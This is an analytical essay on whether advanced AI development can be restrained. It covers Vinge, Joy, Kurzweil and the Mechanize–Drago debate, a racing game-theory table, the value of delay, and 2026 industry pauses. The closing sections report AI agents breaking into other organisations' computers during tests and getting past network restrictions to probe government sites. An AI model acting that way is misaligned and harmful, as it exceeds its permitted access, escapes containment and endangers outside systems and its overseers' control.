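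Vinge thought the curve might still end for technical reasons. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron did far more computing than most estimates allowed, which would have made the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

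Vernor Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it". He argued that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument has a gap, because he supposes that all the world's governments fear the technology, but his conclusion requires someone outside the ban. If only one country forbids a technology, another can develop it, but if every country does, the "someone else" must be a government that cheats or a group that hides. The ban then fails only if other governments can't find and stop them, and Vinge did not discuss how hard finding and stopping them would be.

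He thought people could still influence how superhuman intelligence arrives. He compared its arrival to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He wanted more work on strengthening human thinking, for example by teaming people with computers, and expected this route to be easier than building an AI from scratch.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

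Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, expected computing's exponential growth to continue but still called for restraint. In an essay for Wired (2000), he wrote that he had helped design three families of microprocessor and had until recently expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which implies a doubling every eighteen months.

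Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes uranium or plutonium, but he thought knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with the newer technologies. He also doubted defences would work. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer, had proposed a kind of immune system for the natural world, but Joy objected that it might attack the living things it was meant to protect.

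He concluded, "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment." He meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

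The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. But the American decision did not depend on Soviet honesty. A company that thought an advanced AI would endanger the company itself could likewise stop regardless of what its rivals did, but one that mainly saw something to gain would not.

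Joy knew that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors can detect nuclear tests and measure radioactivity, and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories. But companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to work on "an unprecedented scale" and would meet resistance from people protecting their privacy and trade secrets.

Joy also feared that a race, once begun, would be very hard to end. American physicists started work on the atomic bomb because they were afraid Hitler would get one first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. He put this down mostly to momentum, since the first test was only weeks away.

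### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers, and he often defended Joy's view of what was technically possible. In his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil objected only to giving up whole fields. He asked whether society should tell millions of cancer patients that it was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same methods. Giving up technological progress, he wrote, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".

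He also argued that broad bans would push research underground, where "less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would monopolize the expertise. By 2005 he had added that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop the advance. The philosopher Max More had raised a similar objection in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a month after Joy's essay. He called relinquishment unworkable and ethically appalling, and predicted that it would lead to authoritarian control and still fail.

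Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs but continuing work in the field. He proposed a ban on devices that copy themselves in the natural environment, following a guideline of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. He also supported a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. Self-copying machines would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

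He even accepted temporary halts. In 2005 he cited the mid-1970s moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments, which lasted ten months while biologists agreed on safety rules, and wrote that other fields might need similar pauses. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 remark that controversies like the one over stem cells had not held up a technology for even a week.

Fine-grained relinquishment works when people can separate a dangerous design from the useful ones. Kurzweil did not claim they could do this for AI at or above the human level. He thought an intelligent system would get around any technical barrier, so he relied instead on open markets and on spreading good values in society. He therefore offered neither a broad nor a narrow ban on AI, the technology that people now most often call unstoppable.

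His public statements also became less flexible. In 2003 he wrote in CIO magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped", according to the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he added. In a question-and-answer section of the publicity for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, he replies "It's a little late for that" to the suggestion that perhaps people shouldn't go down this road.

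### Mechanize's restatement

Mechanize is an American start-up that wants to automate all human work. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these "will only delay the inevitable". They argue that societies will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because physics limits what works and economic incentives reward whoever builds it.

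Their evidence comes from the history of invention, not from the price of computing. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigated farms, currency and professional armies, although their peoples had had no contact for more than 10,000 years.

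Barnett and colleagues also discuss the exceptions, arguing that countries could reject nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. They consider one generation without human cloning weak evidence that restraint works, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the proper test is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which several states built despite international efforts to stop them. They add that American controls on strong encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

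The essay concludes that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it. This is the weaker sense of inevitability, in which the technology arrives eventually. The essay sometimes claims more, saying that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. But that choice is still about when automation happens.

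Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI systems to serve individual users, answered them three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025). He named their view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Mechanize's essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and Drago's company depends on a different kind of AI being possible.

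Drago points out that societies have often failed to use technologies within their reach. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These are strong examples against a fixed order of invention, but they come from a time when ideas travelled slowly and few rivals could exploit them.

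He also calls the claim unfalsifiable. If a society does without a technology, Mechanize can say that the technology's advantages were not decisive. The founders could answer this objection by specifying in advance which advantages make a technology unstoppable. Nuclear weapons come close to such a test, and the result lies between the two positions. No one has abolished the bomb, but most countries that could build one have chosen not to, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

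Drago's best evidence that societies can steer technology is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels for decades while the panels were too expensive to compete, and the growing production helped bring down the cost. This supports the claim that societies can choose which technology improves first. It is weaker evidence that they can hold a technology back, because paying people to build something new is much easier than stopping them from building something profitable.

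He hopes that developers can do the same with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues had already argued against this, using the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand. Chess partly supports their argument. Teams of people and computers, which Vinge recommended in 1993, beat chess programs for some years, but the programs later became so strong that a human partner adds little.

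### What surviving accidents shows about policy

In the questions and answers, Kurzweil explains the smoothness of the curve by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but thermodynamics reliably predicts the behaviour of the whole gas. Similarly, he says he cannot predict which company or design will succeed, but he can predict the overall result.

Statistics support part of this. Suppose N projects each vary around their average progress by an amount σ, and their setbacks have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come together. The average of all the projects then varies by

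σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If 100 projects each vary by 50 per cent and their setbacks are unrelated, their average varies by only 5 per cent. If the setbacks have a correlation of 0.25, the average varies by about 25 per cent, and adding more projects hardly reduces that. Bankruptcies and failed designs at different companies largely cancel out, so the trend can be smooth even though its parts are chaotic. The effects of a rule that limits every project at once do not cancel out. Thermodynamics does not imply that a gas is beyond control, since compressing its container raises the pressure.

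The Depression hit many projects at once too, so it is a fairer test than the failure of a single company. But nobody was trying to stop engineers from building better machines, and the American government ended up helping the industry in both the Depression and the Second World War. A trend that survived these shocks could still end quickly if the people who control the industry decided to stop it.

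A defender of inevitability could argue that deliberate policy is a weaker restraint than an accidental slump, because a slump destroys demand, whereas a ban leaves customers willing to pay and so rewards anyone who gets around it. People got around restrictions on encryption because software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders over the internet, but advanced chips are harder to smuggle and much harder to make. How well a ban works therefore depends on what people need to evade it, which a price-performance chart doesn't show.

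### Cheap computing and a particular AI system

Kurzweil's curve describes only the price of computing power. Building an AI system also takes a design, training data, engineers who know how to use them, and someone willing to pay. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the 2017 design on which modern language models depend, that OpenAI began as a non-profit with wealthy donors, and that most of its staff did not expect much of ChatGPT before its release. He thinks these decisions brought advanced AI forward by decades. That figure is a guess, but his examples do show that getting from chips to a product involved human choices.

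Barnett and colleagues have a good counterexample. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If a two-year gap is typical, the availability of hardware comes close to determining when a model is trained. But this is one case, from a period when several companies were racing and nobody was restraining them.

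Cheaper hardware does help the case for futility in another way, by steadily increasing the number of people who could break a rule. Suppose governments limit the largest AI projects, and a small group can afford only a thousandth of the computing such a project needs. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, the price of that computing would fall a thousandfold in 17 years. If better software also cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the small group could afford the project in under five years.

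A limit on large projects is therefore likely to lose its effect unless governments tighten it or extend it to smaller projects. It still provides several years in which only a few organisations can do what it forbids, which is the purpose of the policy for people who want time to make AI safer.

### When and how it arrives

Several people who accept that automation is coming still reject Mechanize's conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog essay by a self-described technological determinist, compares how countries became independent of Britain. The author thinks the empire was bound to end because Britain was too small to keep paying for it. The United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia took power gradually, and the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. All of these countries became independent in name, but people alive at the time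 would have cared a great deal which path their country took.

The essay also uses Mechanize's stream metaphor against it, pointing out that not all water has reached the sea and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish, a religious group in North America, have resisted modern incentives for generations.

*Human agency at stake*, a post on the LessWrong forum, concedes even more. It agrees that people do not choose the order in which they discover technologies, and that automation will come unless a catastrophe prevents it. But it argues that people decide how fast a technology spreads, where they use it and who benefits, and that unequal ownership, not the technology, takes this control away from most people. One of its examples is a submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620. Navies did not use submarines in combat until almost two centuries later, because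 the supporting technology did not exist.

Simultaneous invention, as with the separate groups who began automatic calculators in the 1930s, also shows less about timing than it seems to. Stopping Hall would not have prevented the invention of the aluminium process, because Héroult was working on the same problem. But both men were free to continue, so their reaching it in the same year shows that neither was essential, not how long it would have taken if neither had been allowed to try.

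### The case from competition

The best argument that restraint will fail rests on competition between countries and does not depend on the exponential trend in computing. AI could raise output in almost every occupation, so Barnett and colleagues expect any country that refuses it to fall behind quickly. If one economy grows by 10 per cent a year with AI and another by 2 per cent without it, the first will more than double in size relative to the second in ten years. The military gap could open faster. A government that is certain AI is dangerous might still choose to build it rather than let a hostile state build it first.

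Companies face similar pressure. If one laboratory slows down, its customers, investors and best researchers can move to another, and the dangerous system still gets built. The laboratory that slowed down then has less influence over how safely people use the system.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, they share it safely. If one races, it expects to take 90 and leave 10 for the other, with a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts both. If both race, they expect 50 each, and the chance of disaster rises to 20 per cent. The last two columns subtract the expected loss from a disaster from each firm's share of the prize.

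| Firm's situation | Share of the prize | Chance of disaster | Result if a disaster costs each firm 100 | Result if it costs each firm 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 90 | 15 per cent | 75 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 10 | 15 per cent | −5 | −50 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 per cent | 30 | −30 |

When each firm would lose 100 in a disaster, racing is the better choice whatever the other firm does. It gives 75 instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 30 instead of −5 if the other races. Both firms therefore race and get 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by holding back together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how firms can all sincerely want to slow down and still race.

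The trap disappears if someone changes the payoffs. Suppose the two firms, or their governments, agree to fine a firm that races. In the example, holding back becomes the better choice in every case once the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 35. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the fine must be more than 70. Restraint then depends on whether inspectors can see what firms are doing and whether anyone can punish those that race.

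An agreement to hold back is harder to keep when there are more competitors. If each firm independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 86 per cent with three firms and 21 per cent with thirty. In 2000 Kurzweil assumed a very large number, describing nanotechnology as the work of "myriad projects with diverse goals". Only a handful of companies can now afford the largest AI projects, which need huge data centres full of chips that very few factories can make. Inspecting those data centres and factories would require much less than a worldwide totalitarian state.

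States are harder to bind than companies because no authority stands above them. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their nuclear arsenals, but only after more than two decades of building them up. AI also has more civilian uses than warheads do, so a government that agrees to limit it gives up more.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* on LessWrong, Kulveit objects that Mechanize treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. He thinks civilisation could become better at acting deliberately and then choose its path through the possible technologies. His point is fair, but he is hoping for institutions that do not yet exist, and the competitors are already racing.

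### Belief in inevitability

In the second version of the example, where a disaster costs each firm 400, a firm does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. If q is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 50 − 100q on average and racing is worth 30 − 60q, so the firm should hold back only if it thinks q is below one half.

In that situation, an essay that convinces both firms that the race is unstoppable will cause the race. The chip industry's roadmap relied on shared expectations in much the same way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history, but the belief of influential people that it does "has real consequences".

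The essay's main example is a letter of August 1939 to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and pointed to German interest. The American bomb project eventually followed, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The essay concludes that a warning can start a race to build the thing people fear. But Roosevelt's government could not have known how little Germany would do, and wrongly assuming that Germany would not build a bomb might have been much worse.

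Drago makes a sharper accusation, that people who thought full automation inevitable would not need to recruit engineers to bring it about. He compares the recruiters with Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The accusation is only partly right, because a company can believe that a market will certainly appear and still want to own it. But Mechanize also tells its recruits that they should be glad to speed up automation, and by its own reasoning their work affects the date, so they are partly responsible for the consequences of automation arriving earlier.

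### What a delay is worth

Restraint can be worthwhile even if it must eventually fail. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and increases every risk of the transition. It also gives serious weight to the harm of delay, including children who will die because a medical discovery came late and road deaths that self-driving cars would have prevented.

A simple inequality sets out the trade. A delay is worth having if

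reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of disaster > benefits lost per year × years of delay.

If a disaster would do 500 times as much harm as losing a year's benefits, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. People who estimate the danger differently can reach opposite answers from the same formula. Technology and Society reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. At that level of risk, even a modest improvement in safety would justify a long delay. Someone who puts the danger near zero would see delay only as a loss of benefits.

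The formula also assumes that people use the time well. A pause in training AI systems would not stop chip makers. After five years at the 1.7-year doubling time, a dollar would buy nearly eight times as much computing, and the first company to resume could make a large advance at once. A delay that produced no safety research, rules or inspections could therefore leave the world in more danger than before.

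### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now follows the logic of a prisoner's dilemma, since the company's restraint depends on its position relative to competitors.

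Anthropic and its rival OpenAI paused some of their work that summer anyway, after their systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

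OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got past network restrictions during training. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the model and the chips already existed.

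These pauses show that companies can stop when they see the danger as their own. They are weaker evidence that an industry can stop, because the other companies kept going. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed broader measures, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, the industry coordinating the pace of progress, and governments cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. The competitive argument would lead us to expect this, since a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind but could lose its place by slowing down alone.

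The American government declined to provide the missing coordination. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. His refusal is evidence that restraint lacks political support in Washington, but it doesn't show that restraint would fail, because nobody has tried it.

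No measured trend had visibly changed by early October 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024. The model with the top score came out on 3 September, so the pauses may have come too late to affect much of its development.

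They were also too short to detect. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, close to the 0.4 points by which Epoch AI's figures for the same older model have differed between editions. The index follows the best model from any company, so a rival's release can hide one firm's pause, just as a chart of record-setting computers hides a bad year. If ordinary variation between releases is about two points, a shortfall would have to reach about four points to stand out, which would require all the leading companies to halt at once for more than three months.
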